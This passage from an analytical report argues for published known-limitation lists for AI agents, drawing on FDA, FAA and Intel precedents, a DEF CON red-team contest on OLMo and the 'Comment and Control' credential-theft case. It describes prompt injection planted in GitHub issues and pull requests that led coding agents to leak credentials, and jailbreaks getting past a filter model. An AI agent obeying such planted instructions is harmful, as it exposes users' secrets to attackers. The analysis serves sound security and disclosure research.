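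One entry warns that the computer may hang as it leaves a low-power state if the processor is colder than 5°C and a particular supply voltage is below 1.25 volts. Intel has no workaround. A company building equipment for cold warehouses would want to know this before choosing the chip, but an office laptop buyer can ignore it. Another entry describes a problem that can occur when software changes a program while a second processor is running it, and refers programmers to a procedure that avoids it. Some entries describe errors with no known practical effect. For example, a port may send 15 signals where the specification requires 16, but the receiver needs to detect only two.

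The document also contains a legal notice that says "No computer system can be absolutely secure." Like the warning that an AI agent "may be vulnerable to prompt injection", this gives engineers nothing specific to design around, unlike the numbered entries. Intel tells engineers to assume that every chip of a given version has every error listed for that version.

The list had 33 entries in April, gained one in May and three more in July. An agent's list would probably need revising more often, because its developer can change the model or the prompt overnight. It would also need counts of how often each failure occurred. Intel mostly writes that something "may" happen and gives no rate, although several entries state the exact conditions.

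In medicine, the list of unfixed faults goes to a regulator. FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) is guidance for companies that want the US Food and Drug Administration to clear or approve a device containing software. FDA asks for a list of "unresolved anomalies", defects that a company has decided not to correct. For each one, the company should describe:

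- the defect itself
- how someone discovered it and, where possible, its root cause
- its effect on safety and effectiveness, including how people operate the device
- the outcome of that evaluation
- the reason, based on risk, for not fixing it

The last item would improve an agent's public list of known limitations. For example, customers could compare the reason "We have not restricted recipients because most customers write to new people every day" with their own situation.

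The FDA also warns that people often can't estimate the probability of a software failure properly, and suggests assuming the failure will happen when they can't. Testers of agents can do a little better because they can measure how often a given attack works. But they can't measure how often criminals will try it, so a developer deciding what to leave unfixed would do well to assume that they will. The guidance, which isn't legally binding, recommends that companies tell users about workarounds "where appropriate" but doesn't ask them to publish the list.

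IEC 62304, the international standard for developing medical-device software, requires manufacturers to keep a similar record of all known "residual anomalies" and check that they don't contribute to an unacceptable risk. IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), an amendment to the standard, states that the standard doesn't cover a device's validation and final release, so a complete list is not enough to put a product on sale.

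Aviation has a system for passing such lists along a chain of suppliers. *Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2022), voluntary guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines an open problem report as one that has not been closed by the time the FAA approves a piece of equipment or an aircraft. The supplier prepares a summary for the companies affected by the problem, and for the FAA on request. The summary identifies the affected part and describes the problem, the conditions under which it occurs, and any links to other open problems. For problems that affect safety or function, it also gives mitigations and operating restrictions. The FAA wants descriptions that the recipients can understand.

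It also limits what may stay on the list. The supplier should resolve any "significant" problem before approval unless mitigations or a good justification make its effect on safety acceptable. A problem is significant if it could lead to a major, hazardous or catastrophic failure or affect compliance with the operating rules. An agent developer could adopt a similar rule and refuse to release a product with a Critical finding on its known-limitation list.

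Like model developers, parts suppliers don't know how customers will use their products, and two more of the FAA's rules address this. When grading a problem, a supplier may rely on a safeguard that another company controls only after confirming it with that company. If a problem might be functional in one aircraft and significant in another, the supplier should grade it as significant. By the same reasoning, the developer of Model M couldn't downgrade the invoice flaw by assuming that every deployer makes users approve outgoing mail.

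| List | Who receives it | When a serious fault may stay on it |
|---|---|---|
| Unresolved anomalies (FDA) | The regulator; users hear about workarounds where appropriate | When the company can justify the risk |
| Residual anomalies (IEC 62304) | The manufacturer and anyone who inspects its files | When the manufacturer judges that it adds no unacceptable risk |
| Open problem reports (FAA) | Companies that the problem affects; the regulator on request | When mitigations or a justification make the effect on safety acceptable |
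| Processor errata (Intel) | Anyone | Whenever Intel decides not to fix it |

Of the four precedents, only Intel's list is public. In medicine and aviation, companies write mainly for readers who can demand changes before the product reaches anyone. The precedents support keeping a precise list, but three of them don't show that a developer should publish it.

### From model cards to system cards

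AI developers began by documenting the model alone. In 2019, Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short account of a trained model's intended uses, its test results for different groups of people, and caveats. Their examples covered a model that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects abusive comments. Each model had a single task, so its intended use fitted into a few lines.

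A system card covers the product around the model, including its filters and other safeguards. This matters for agents because the same model can leak an invoice in one harness and not in another. Staufer and colleagues list a dozen formats for documenting AI, including model cards, system cards and safety cases. They know of no comparable format made for agents, apart from the "agent cards" in their own index and its predecessor.

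*To Err is AI* describes a contest at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024 that tested how well a model card works as a standard for judging flaws. The 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A flaw meant unexpected behaviour outside the developers' documented intent and scope. To give participants something to contradict, the organisers wrote a new model card with deliberately excessive claims, including that OLMo supported all common uses of a language model. A panel judged whether each reported problem was important, supported by the evidence and in violation of the documentation. Participants submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 prize money.

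The panel returned most reports at the first stage of review. Many participants sent in one prompt that had produced one harmful answer. The panel wanted evidence of a systematic problem, because a single failure doesn't contradict a claim about a system that everyone expects to fail occasionally. On the first day it introduced prizes of $50 for interesting single prompts and $500 for systematic failures. Participants then produced single-prompt jailbreaks in bulk, and by that evening the panel had stopped paying for them. One security engineer was frustrated that the panel first rejected single prompts and later refused to pay for jailbreaks, but the $50 prizes kept him going. He went on to demonstrate systematic failures and earned $2,350 in all.

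These disputes would have been easier to settle if the card had given rates. If the organisers had claimed that OLMo's filter blocked 95% of a certain kind of harmful request, a participant could have refuted the claim with a large enough sample, and both sides would have known in advance what counted as proof. The invented entry can be refuted in the same way. If another team had got 40 invoices from 150 of its own rewordings, it would have shown that the published count was much too optimistic.

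The contest also showed why documentation has to describe the whole system. OLMo worked alongside WildGuard, a separate model that looked for harmful requests. While handling reports, the panel discovered that the organisers had connected the two more loosely than it expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the software prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, instead of returning a fixed refusal. OLMo could still answer, so jailbreaks worked more often. Participants couldn't see how the two were connected, so they couldn't tell whether they had found a weakness in OLMo, in WildGuard or in the connection between them.

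### How a published limitation can define a flaw away

One participant, a policy researcher, reasoned that a model suited to all common uses should be able to give legal advice. OLMo readily gave it, and some of the advice was wrong or invented. The panel accepted the report and changed the model card to exclude legal advice. Other documentation, which the participants had not seen, already excluded it.

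*To Err is AI* presents the change as an improvement that makes responsible users much less likely to repeat the harm. This is plausible, because the card now clearly warns lawyers who read it. But the paper reports no measurements of what users did afterwards, and the new sentence didn't stop OLMo from inventing case law. If a flaw is defined as behaviour that allows a policy violation, a developer can remove the flaw by rewriting the policy. The next participant to report false legal advice could no longer show that it contradicted the card.

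The invented developer could do the same with the sentence "Not intended for mailboxes that receive mail from outside the organisation." The invoice attack would then fall outside the intended use, and the developer could drop the flaw from the list without changing the assistant. Almost all customers have mailboxes that receive outside mail, so nearly everyone who bought the product would be using it in a way the developer says it is not intended for.

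Narrowing the use is sometimes the right decision. A developer without lawyers can't judge whether legal answers are correct, so it shouldn't claim that they are. *To Err is AI* recommends that an organisation unprepared to judge flaw reports about a use consider prohibiting that use and adjusting the model to refuse such requests. The refusals help enforce a restriction that would otherwise exist only in a document. For the email assistant, the equivalent would be a harness that doesn't pass outside mail to the model.

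Medical regulators have thought about this problem for longer. FDA ranks safer design first among ways to control a risk, protective measures such as alarms second, and information such as written warnings last. It also expects companies to analyse reasonably foreseeable misuse, so a manufacturer can't drop a hazard from its analysis just by telling people not to do something they will obviously do. Under that rule, the invented developer would still have to analyse what happens when outside mail arrives.

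A developer who restricts a use can also keep the flaw on the list, with the date of the restriction, so that readers can see the behaviour still exists. The organisers of the DEF CON contest did something similar by publishing a comparison of the old and new versions of the model card, which shows that the exclusion of legal advice was added after the report.

Part of the trouble is that developers usually offer general-purpose models for almost any use, then exclude uses one at a time as problems appear. *To Err is AI* calls this denylisting and contrasts it with allowlisting, in which the developer names the uses it supports and treats all others as unsupported. Safety cases are closer to allowlisting, because engineers collect evidence for particular uses. An allowlist makes it harder to exclude a use quietly after a bad report, since the developer would have to withdraw a use it had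 promised to support. But a developer could also avoid responsibility by publishing a very short allowlist for a product that everyone uses more widely. According to the paper, the best solution will probably combine the two approaches.

### What developers of agents publish

Most agent developers publish too little for readers to dispute the wording. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* covers 30 widely used products as they stood on 31 December 2025. Twelve are chat applications with tools, five are browser agents and 13 are platforms for automating office work. Seven experts searched public documents for 45 pieces of information about each product, and a second person checked every entry.

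Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (Another passage in the same paper lists only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.) Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. They could document third-party testing for only three.

Eight of the 45 pieces of information about each agent concern safety. Across the 30 agents, 135 of the 240 safety items were missing. The share missing was 66% for office platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat applications. Claude Code was the only product with public information on all eight items. Moonshot AI and Manus each had information on one.

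Like the AI Risk Quadrant's 17%, these figures measure disclosure. Staufer and colleagues gave companies four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. They also ignored documents about the underlying model, so an agent gets no credit for its model's system card, however detailed. That seems right, since tests of a model alone don't cover the tools and permissions that an agent adds. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the products operate at the frontier of autonomy, and only the four with their own cards disclose any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

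*The 2025 AI Agent Index* records documented prompt-injection vulnerabilities for two of its 30 agents, both among the five browser agents. Some of the other 28 also had such flaws. Rehberger's reports of August 2025 had described them in ChatGPT, Codex and Claude Code, which are all in the index. Eight of the 30 agents had known incidents or reported security concerns of some kind.

Vague entries are easy to find in the case studies. HubSpot, which makes business software, discloses that an outside company penetration-tested its Breeze agents but publishes neither the method nor the results, so customers can't tell whether the testers tried planted instructions. Perplexity has published research on defending against prompt injection, but no safety evaluation of Comet, its browser agent. Comet carries out tasks without pausing for approval, and in 2025 security researchers found several ways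 for malicious web pages and links to control it or extract data from connected services. Users could learn from an entry as specific as Intel's which versions those attacks worked on and whether they still work.

On platforms like HubSpot's, it isn't obvious who should write the list. The platform operator doesn't know what each customer will connect its agent to, and the customer can't see how the platform or the model works. In aviation, each supplier reports the open problems in its own part, and the next company accounts for them when it assesses the whole system. The same arrangement would suit agents. The model developer would publish how often Model M follows planted instructions, the harness maker would publish which actions go through without a check, and the deployer would consider both alongside the permissions it gives the agent.

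### What the law requires

European law already requires some disclosure along this chain. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models, except some open-source ones, to give companies that build on them enough documentation to understand what the models can and can't do. Developers must also keep a technical file for the authorities. For the most capable models, which the act treats as posing a systemic risk, this file must explain how the developer looked for limitations and describe any red-teaming. The act doesn't require developers to publish either document in full. Both documents cover the model, so neither would record a missing recipient check in another company's harness.

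Article 13 of the act comes closer to requiring a known-limitation list. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to give deployers instructions that state the system's limitations, including known or foreseeable circumstances in which it could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. This duty doesn't apply yet. It probably wouldn't cover an ordinary email assistant anyway, unless a customer used the assistant for something on the act's high-risk list, such as sorting job applications.

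California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When they release a new model, they must publish its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state to what extent outside evaluators took part. Under the law, "catastrophic" applies only to events such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Developers may remove details to protect trade secrets or security.

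A developer could comply with the Californian law without disclosing that its agent sometimes sends invoices to strangers. The law would require it to publish "Not intended for mailboxes that receive mail from outside the organisation" if that were a general restriction on the model, but not the nine successful attacks that led to the restriction.

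## Whether publishing known limitations does good

In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan published "Comment and Control", an attack on three AI agents that work inside GitHub, a site where many programmers store and discuss code. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli* (Guan, 2026) covers Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. All three read text that strangers can write, such as a bug report or the title of a proposed code change (a "pull request"), and all three could reach the project's keys and access tokens. Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University planted instructions in that text, and the agents posted the credentials on GitHub, where an attacker could read them.

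All three companies had received and paid for private reports before Guan published. According to *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026), none had assigned a CVE, the public identifier that security scanners look for, or issued an advisory to users.

| | Anthropic | Google | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | $100 | $1,337 | $500 |
| Reply to Guan | Rated the flaw critical, but said the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" | Accepted the report | First closed it as a known issue that staff couldn't reproduce, then called it an architectural limitation |
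| Change | Blocked one command and updated the documentation | Added protective instructions to the system prompt | Said it was exploring further restrictions |

GitHub reopened the report only after Guan used the agent's code to show that its developers had meant to prevent such leaks. The account of Google's change also comes from Guan, in an update to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. None of the three companies answered Lyons's questions.

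### When Anthropic's warning appeared

VentureBeat's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* says in its headline that one vendor's system card "predicted it". The article attributes to the Claude Opus 4.7 system card a statement that the review tool is "not hardened against prompt injection". A warning that came before the attack would be a strong argument for publishing limitations, because customers could have used it to protect themselves.

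The dates don't fit that account:

- 6 August 2025: Anthropic launches the review tool, in Anthropic's *Automate security reviews with Claude Code* (2025).
- October 2025: Guan reports the flaw to Anthropic privately.
- November 2025: Anthropic pays him and updates the "security considerations" in the tool's documentation.
- 15 April 2026: Guan publishes the attack.
- 16 April 2026: Anthropic releases Opus 4.7, the subject of Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026).

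A system card for a model released in April 2026 can't have predicted an attack that the same company had paid for the previous November. The words VentureBeat quotes also appear in the tool's own documentation, Anthropic's *Claude Code Security Reviewer*, but Guan and Lyons both say Anthropic added them after the private report. They describe the change as an update, so the documentation may have had a weaker caution before. Anthropic's general security page for Claude Code, *How we approach security*, warns that "no system is completely immune to all attacks", but it doesn't advise against using the review tool on strangers' code.

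So the report led to the warning. The case still gives some support to publishing, because anyone who read the documentation after November had about five months to act before the details became public. Nobody seems to have measured how many people acted.

### Warnings that users can act on

The most direct benefit of publishing a limitation is that users can add a safeguard or stop using the product for the affected task. In its warning, Anthropic tells users to do both, by running the tool only on pull requests they trust and turning on a GitHub setting that stops automated jobs from running on an outsider's pull request until a maintainer (someone who looks after the project) has reviewed it.

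That safeguard has a drawback. The tool looks for security holes in new code, and projects need that check most for code from strangers. A maintainer who follows the advice has to look through a stranger's submission by hand before running the automated reviewer on it. Some projects will decide that the tool is no longer worth having. A vendor would not like that, but it is a good outcome of publishing the limitation.

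Disclosing a flaw can help users even when the developer can't fix it, because they may be able to limit their own exposure. GitHub couldn't quickly change what it called an architectural limitation, but its customers could decide which bug reports to assign to the agent. If anything, users need to hear about a permanent flaw more than a temporary one, since they'll be exposed to it for longer. Developers sometimes argue that disclosing an unfixable flaw does no good. This argument is stronger when users have no safeguard and can't do without the product, because then publication may help only attackers.

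A second objection, and a reasonable one, is that nobody reads the warnings. Anthropic's warning is in the documentation file on the tool's GitHub page. An Anthropic help page explains that the tool, once installed, "will automatically review every pull request" when someone opens it. A maintainer who set the tool up from that sentence would do the opposite of what the warning advises.

Length makes the problem worse. In *Complex Disclosure* (2022), the economists Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin ran an experiment in which one player had to reveal a number truthfully but could present it as a string of numbers for the other player to add up. Players with something to hide used the complicated form and benefited, because their readers made systematic mistakes. Laboratory arithmetic is weak evidence of how often a security engineer would miss a sentence in a system card, but the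 experiment suggests that a developer can disclose a weakness in full and still benefit when readers fail to notice it.

A list of known limitations can help people who never read it. A company's security team can read it and change a setting for thousands of staff. Developers can also put the warning where users make the decision. For example, they could prevent the review tool from starting on a public project until the maintainer turned on the approval setting or confirmed that they understood the risk. Even maintainers who had never opened the documentation would then see the warning.

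### People who keep an old version

Fixing a flaw doesn't protect customers who keep running the flawed version. Guan told Lyons he knew that some users had pinned their projects to a vulnerable version, so the projects would keep using it and ignore later ones. Without an advisory, he said, those users might never find out about the flaw.

Anthropic's sample configuration fetches the latest version of the review tool each time it runs, so a project that copied the sample would have received the fix automatically. Careful teams often pin such tools to a version they have checked, so that a tampered update can't reach them. Here, pinning also blocked the fix, so those teams kept the flaw.

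A change to the documentation does little for people who have already installed the software, because they rarely reread the instructions. CVEs and advisories reach them through scanners, which compare the software a company runs with public lists of vulnerable versions and raise an alert when they find a match. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* notes that a scanner can't flag a flaw with no CVE. Existing users will also rarely see a list of known limitations on a developer's website unless the developer sends them a notice.

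The Next Web attributes the vendors' silence partly to the lack of an established framework for disclosing flaws in agents, but doesn't accept this as an excuse. Willison's summary of the August 2025 disclosures includes CVE-2025-53773, for a prompt injection in GitHub Copilot, so VentureBeat is wrong to state that nobody had yet issued a CVE for prompt injection in a coding agent. Microsoft owns GitHub, so at least one of the three companies had a product with such a CVE eight months before Guan's post. Anthropic issued one itself in June 2026 for the last of the flaws that Meged found in Claude Code. The CVE system is an awkward fit for model behaviour, but it can record an affected version of a coding tool.

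This argument is weaker for products that run on the developer's own servers. All users of the invented email assistant move from revision 18 of the system prompt to revision 19 at the same moment. They still have a reason to want a notice, because the flaw may have affected them before it was fixed. A company that learns its assistant could have mailed out documents in May can search its May logs. In the GitHub case, an attacker could delete the visible traces, so a project's owner might replace the stolen keys only if a vendor told them to.

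### What attackers learn

The usual objection to publishing is that it also informs attackers, and evidence from ordinary software partly supports this. Bilge and Dumitraş (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, used records from millions of computers to study flaws that attackers had exploited before the public knew about them. After disclosure, the volume of attacks on these flaws rose by up to 100,000 times. That figure is the maximum, covers only flaws that were already being exploited, and does not show how many attacks succeeded. Even so, the increase suggests that some attackers had not known about these flaws before disclosure.

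A simple estimate shows what publication has to achieve to make up for this. Suppose a share *q* of customers read the entry and protect themselves completely, while the number of attacks on each customer becomes *k* times as large. Total losses fall only if:

(1 − *q*) × *k* < 1

If 20% of customers act on a warning, publishing it reduces losses as long as attacks rise by less than a quarter. If 80% act, attacks could rise almost fivefold without increasing losses. The two objections are therefore connected, because the fewer people read a warning, the more likely it is to do net harm.

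Developers can raise *q* by sending the notice directly to customers, and keep *k* down by leaving out the details of the attack, as the entry for the invented assistant does.

Leaving the details out of a notice protects an agent less than it protects ordinary software. An attacker who reads that a program mishandles a certain kind of image file still needs days of difficult work to build the file. An attacker who reads that an assistant sometimes obeys instructions in incoming mail can write the attack in plain English, and needs only patience and a few rewordings. But anyone interested in attacking agents has known about prompt injection since 2022, so a notice about the general weakness adds little. The danger is in publishing a specific fact that an outsider couldn't easily guess, such as which approved website lets data out.

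### Checking claims and avoiding repeated work

Publication also lets outsiders check a developer's claims, but only if testing could show those claims to be false. The statement "Not hardened against prompt injection" is honest, but no experiment could contradict it. If the developer publishes an attack success rate for a stated version and kind of attack, outsiders can measure the rate themselves and might find the published figure too low.

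Developers differ in how much of this they provide. An earlier comparison by VentureBeat found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 gave scores on prompt-injection benchmarks but didn't break down attack success by type of product or show how it changed with repeated attempts. Google's card for Gemini 3 called it "our most secure model yet" and reported improvements over earlier models without absolute rates. An outsider who hijacked Gemini 3 in 10% of attempts would have no published rate to compare that with.

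Anthropic publishes more figures. When it announced Opus 4.7, it described the model as better than its predecessor at resisting prompt injection and referred readers to the system card. But a model's rates are a poor guide to the safety of a tool like the security reviewer, whose main weakness was in the harness. The tool could run commands on a machine that held credentials, and VentureBeat argues that reviewing code didn't require that access. A better model might follow the planted instruction less often, but it would still have access to the credentials when it did. VentureBeat also notes that Anthropic applies some protections to agents' actions that the card doesn't document, so outsiders can't check them.

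Publishing known limitations also means testers needn't spend time on them. GitHub told Guan that he had found a "previously identified architectural limitation". If GitHub had published it, he could have started from there instead of taking apart the agent's code to prove that the problem was real. GitHub's customers would also have known about the limitation, as its engineers did.

GitHub's reply also shows why known flaws need further testing. The company had identified the limitation in principle, but Guan demonstrated that an outsider could use it to get credentials past three separate protections, and GitHub thanked him for prompting internal discussion. A tester who saw the flaw listed as "known" might not have investigated it. A developer can reduce that risk by stating what it already knows and inviting reports that add to it, for example by paying for a method that works more often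 or reaches more valuable data.

A related danger of a longer list is that readers may mistake a detailed account of some flaws for a complete one, and assume that anything unlisted is sound. Naming the untested areas on the same page only partly helps, because a developer can list only the gaps it has thought of. Even so, a reader with no list at all is likely to assume that the whole system is sound.

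### Effects on the speed and quality of repairs

A public flaw embarrasses its developer, who then has more reason to fix it. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, using combined records from the CERT Coordination Center and SecurityFocus, a site that published vulnerabilities. They estimated that, at any given moment, a vendor that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to release one if the flaw was public.

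Suppose a vendor has a 1% chance each day of releasing the patch. The chance that the patch is out would reach 50% after about 69 days. With a 2.5% chance each day, it would take about 27 days. These daily chances are invented, but their ratio is close to the one in the study.

Faster repairs improve the balance with attackers. If the flaw lasts only a fraction *s* as long as it would have done in secret, the earlier condition becomes:

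(1 − *q*) × *k* × *s* < 1

If the daily chance of a repair is 2.5 times as high, the average wait falls to 40% of what it was. If 20% of customers also protect themselves, attacks could roughly triple before publication did more harm than good. Without the faster repairs, attacks could rise by only a quarter. A large part of the case for publishing therefore depends on whether it speeds up repairs.

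The figure may not apply to agents, for several reasons. Arora and colleagues compared flaws that had become public with flaws that hadn't yet, and the two groups may have differed in ways the statistics missed. They also found that vendors responded more slowly when someone other than CERT had disclosed the flaw. A developer that lists a limitation on its own website is under less pressure than one given a deadline by a well-known coordinator. Even deadlines don't always work, as Rehberger found with his 2025 reports.

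The study also measured when a patch appeared. This works for most software bugs, because the patch usually removes the bug. With agents, a vendor under pressure can release a narrow change within a day and leave the weakness in place. Comment and Control is a case of quick but partial repair. Publicity didn't cause it, because Anthropic had already blocked the command by November. Guan might have planned to publish from the start, and Anthropic would have known this, but we can't tell from the dates whether that affected the repair.

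According to SecurityWeek, he thinks the attack on Anthropic's tool still works in principle with different wording, because the company blocked one command instead of allowing only the tools a reviewer needs. He didn't attempt a full bypass after the change, so this is a well-informed prediction, not a test result. Google's change left the agent with the same tools as before.

The most serious objection to known-limitation lists is that a developer may feel it has dealt with a flaw once it has published a warning. Anthropic warns users that the tool isn't hardened against prompt injection, which sounds like an unavoidable property of language models. The model's tendency to follow planted text may be unavoidable, but its access to a command line with credentials nearby was a design choice that Anthropic could have changed.

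Supporters of publication can reply that without the warning, users would have had the same tool and known less about it. The warning also lets outsiders see and criticise the company's choice to advise users rather than restrict the tool, as Guan did. But this reply works only if the entry makes that choice visible. Anthropic's two-sentence entry gives no reason for leaving the weakness in place and no date for reconsidering that decision. Including both, in the form the FDA recommends to device makers, would make it harder for a company to mistake a warning for a fix.

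### Why silence rarely counts against a developer

If customers reacted sensibly to missing information, nobody would have to persuade developers to publish. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained why in 1981. Suppose every product has a quality from 1 to 5, sellers can prove their product's quality at no cost, and buyers know this. If all sellers kept quiet, buyers would assume the average, which is 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would reveal their quality. Buyers would then know that a silent seller had a 1, a 2 or a 3, and would assume 2, so sellers with a 3 would reveal theirs. Sellers with a 2 would then do the same to avoid being grouped with the 1s. In the end only sellers with a 1 would stay silent, and buyers would assume that any silent seller had a 1.

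Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). In their experiment, a "sender" saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose either to report it truthfully or to say nothing. A "receiver" then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high. Senders reported high numbers and tended to withhold low ones. Receivers were not suspicious enough of silence and guessed too high when they heard nothing. Senders expected this, correctly on average, so it made sense for them to withhold low numbers. Receivers did better when they got repeated feedback.

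Buyers of agents are in a worse position than those receivers. They don't know whether a silent developer has bad results or has never run the tests. This gives a developer with poor results a plausible excuse for silence. It also gives developers a reason not to test, since a company that hasn't measured its attack success rate has no bad result to hide. Buyers also get very little feedback. A receiver could learn the true number after each round, but a company whose assistant leaks an invoice may never find out. However, the experiment used small stakes and ordinary participants. Professional buyers with a contract to negotiate may be more sceptical, and they can ask the developer directly, which the receivers couldn't do.

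Publishing therefore puts a developer at a disadvantage. Suppose a customer comparing the three GitHub agents had found a warning about prompt injection for only one of them. The customer would naturally conclude that this one was the least safe, even though the same pattern of attack worked on all three. The invented developer likewise has to expect that "9 of 150" will make it look worse to some customers than a rival that publishes nothing.

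Developers often leave out limitations when nobody requires them to publish them. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face and found that developers had filled in the training section in about 74% of them, but the limitations section in only about 17%. The cards follow a common template with a heading for limitations, so most of these developers left that section empty despite being prompted to fill it in.

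The study doesn't show why developers left the limitations section blank. Many of the models on Hugging Face come from students, hobbyists and small teams, who may have been busy or never looked for limitations. Companies that sell agents have more staff and more to lose. A filled-in section isn't necessarily useful, since Liang and colleagues counted any text, even a vague caution. The figure is best taken as evidence that a template alone achieves little. The AI Agent Index found similar gaps among well-funded companies, for which lack of time is a less convincing explanation.

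Liang and colleagues also added detailed cards to 42 popular models whose cards were sparse or missing, and found a moderate association with more weekly downloads. This may reassure developers who fear that documentation drives users away. However, the new cards covered much more than limitations, and a user who downloads a free model risks less than a company that connects an agent to its email.

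Companies also worry that a published flaw will be used against them in court. A claimant's lawyer would certainly quote the list to prove that the developer knew about the problem, but the developer's internal register and its correspondence with the finder can prove the same thing. In the GitHub case, for example, Anthropic had rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 in writing. Many legal systems also hold makers responsible for failing to warn of a danger they knew about, so not publishing is also legally risky. Which risk is greater depends on the country and the contract.

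A warning can shift responsibility from the developer to the customer. According to VentureBeat, users who let the Claude tool process strangers' pull requests accept additional risk and are responsible for restricting the agent's permissions. If a customer suffers a leak, the developer might therefore cite the published limitation against them. That seems fair if the warning was easy to find and the safeguard was practical. It is much less fair if the warning was deep in a long document and the developer told customers on another page to let the tool run on everything.

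### Staged disclosure

The dispute over whether publication helps attackers is mostly about releasing working attacks, but users benefit mostly from learning the remedy. In staged disclosure, the developer first publishes the class of flaw, the affected versions and what users can do, and delays or withholds the details needed to repeat the attack.

Security researchers already do something close to this. They usually report a flaw to the vendor privately and publish it only after the vendor has released a fix or a deadline has passed. In July 2025 Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, began a trial of earlier announcements. Under its *Policy and Disclosure: 2025 Edition*, the team names the affected vendor and product within about a week of reporting a flaw and says when the 90-day deadline expires, but gives no technical details. Users learn that a problem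 exists but not how to protect themselves, so the announcements mainly put pressure on vendors and warn companies that build on the affected product.

Agents could often go further at that point, because the fix is frequently an existing setting. The stages for the invented assistant might look like this.

| When | What the developer publishes | What it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Testers confirm that approval for outgoing mail stops the attack | The class of flaw, affected versions, and advice to switch on approval, sent to every customer | The messages, and which rewordings work best |
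| After each retest | The new counts and the current status | The same |
| The recipient check is in place | The fixed version, and advice on searching old logs for leaks | Any message that still makes the model follow a stranger's instructions |
| Customers have had time to update | How the attack got past the old harness | The same |

By this standard, the invented developer was slow. Its testers found the flaw on 11 May, but it didn't publish the entry until 10 June. The engineers may have wanted to finish revision 19 first, but customers could have switched on approval at any time without waiting for it.

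Anthropic's handling of Guan's report resembled a staged disclosure. The company published a warning with a remedy in November, and the details followed in April. The November warning was incomplete because it didn't list the affected versions and reached only people who happened to read the documentation. If Anthropic had also issued an advisory that month with the same two sentences and a version number, users who had pinned a version would have known what to do, and the details of how Guan wrote his pull request would have stayed private.

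Publishing a flaw in one vendor's product can expose other vendors that share it. Guan found the flaw in Anthropic's agent first, then tested Google's and GitHub's. A prominent advisory from Anthropic in November might have led attackers to try the same method on the other two agents before Google and GitHub had heard of it. Software companies that share a faulty component have long coordinated their announcements. But the weakness in agents comes from how models read text, so almost any developer could be affected, and waiting for all of them would mean waiting indefinitely. It makes more sense to warn the makers of the most similar products privately and then publish on a fixed date, whether or not they have finished their fixes.

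The last stage is also harder for agents than for ordinary software. Once nearly everyone has installed a patch, publishing the old attack does little damage and helps other engineers learn. An attack that exploits a model's tendency to follow instructions may keep working for years and may also work on competitors' models, so a developer can reasonably keep its wording private for that long. But customers then have to trust the developer's account of how often the attack succeeds and whether the latest change has helped. An outside tester who keeps the attack messages and reruns them on each version could publish how often they succeed without revealing the wording. Dziemian and colleagues similarly offer to run their unpublished attacks for others.
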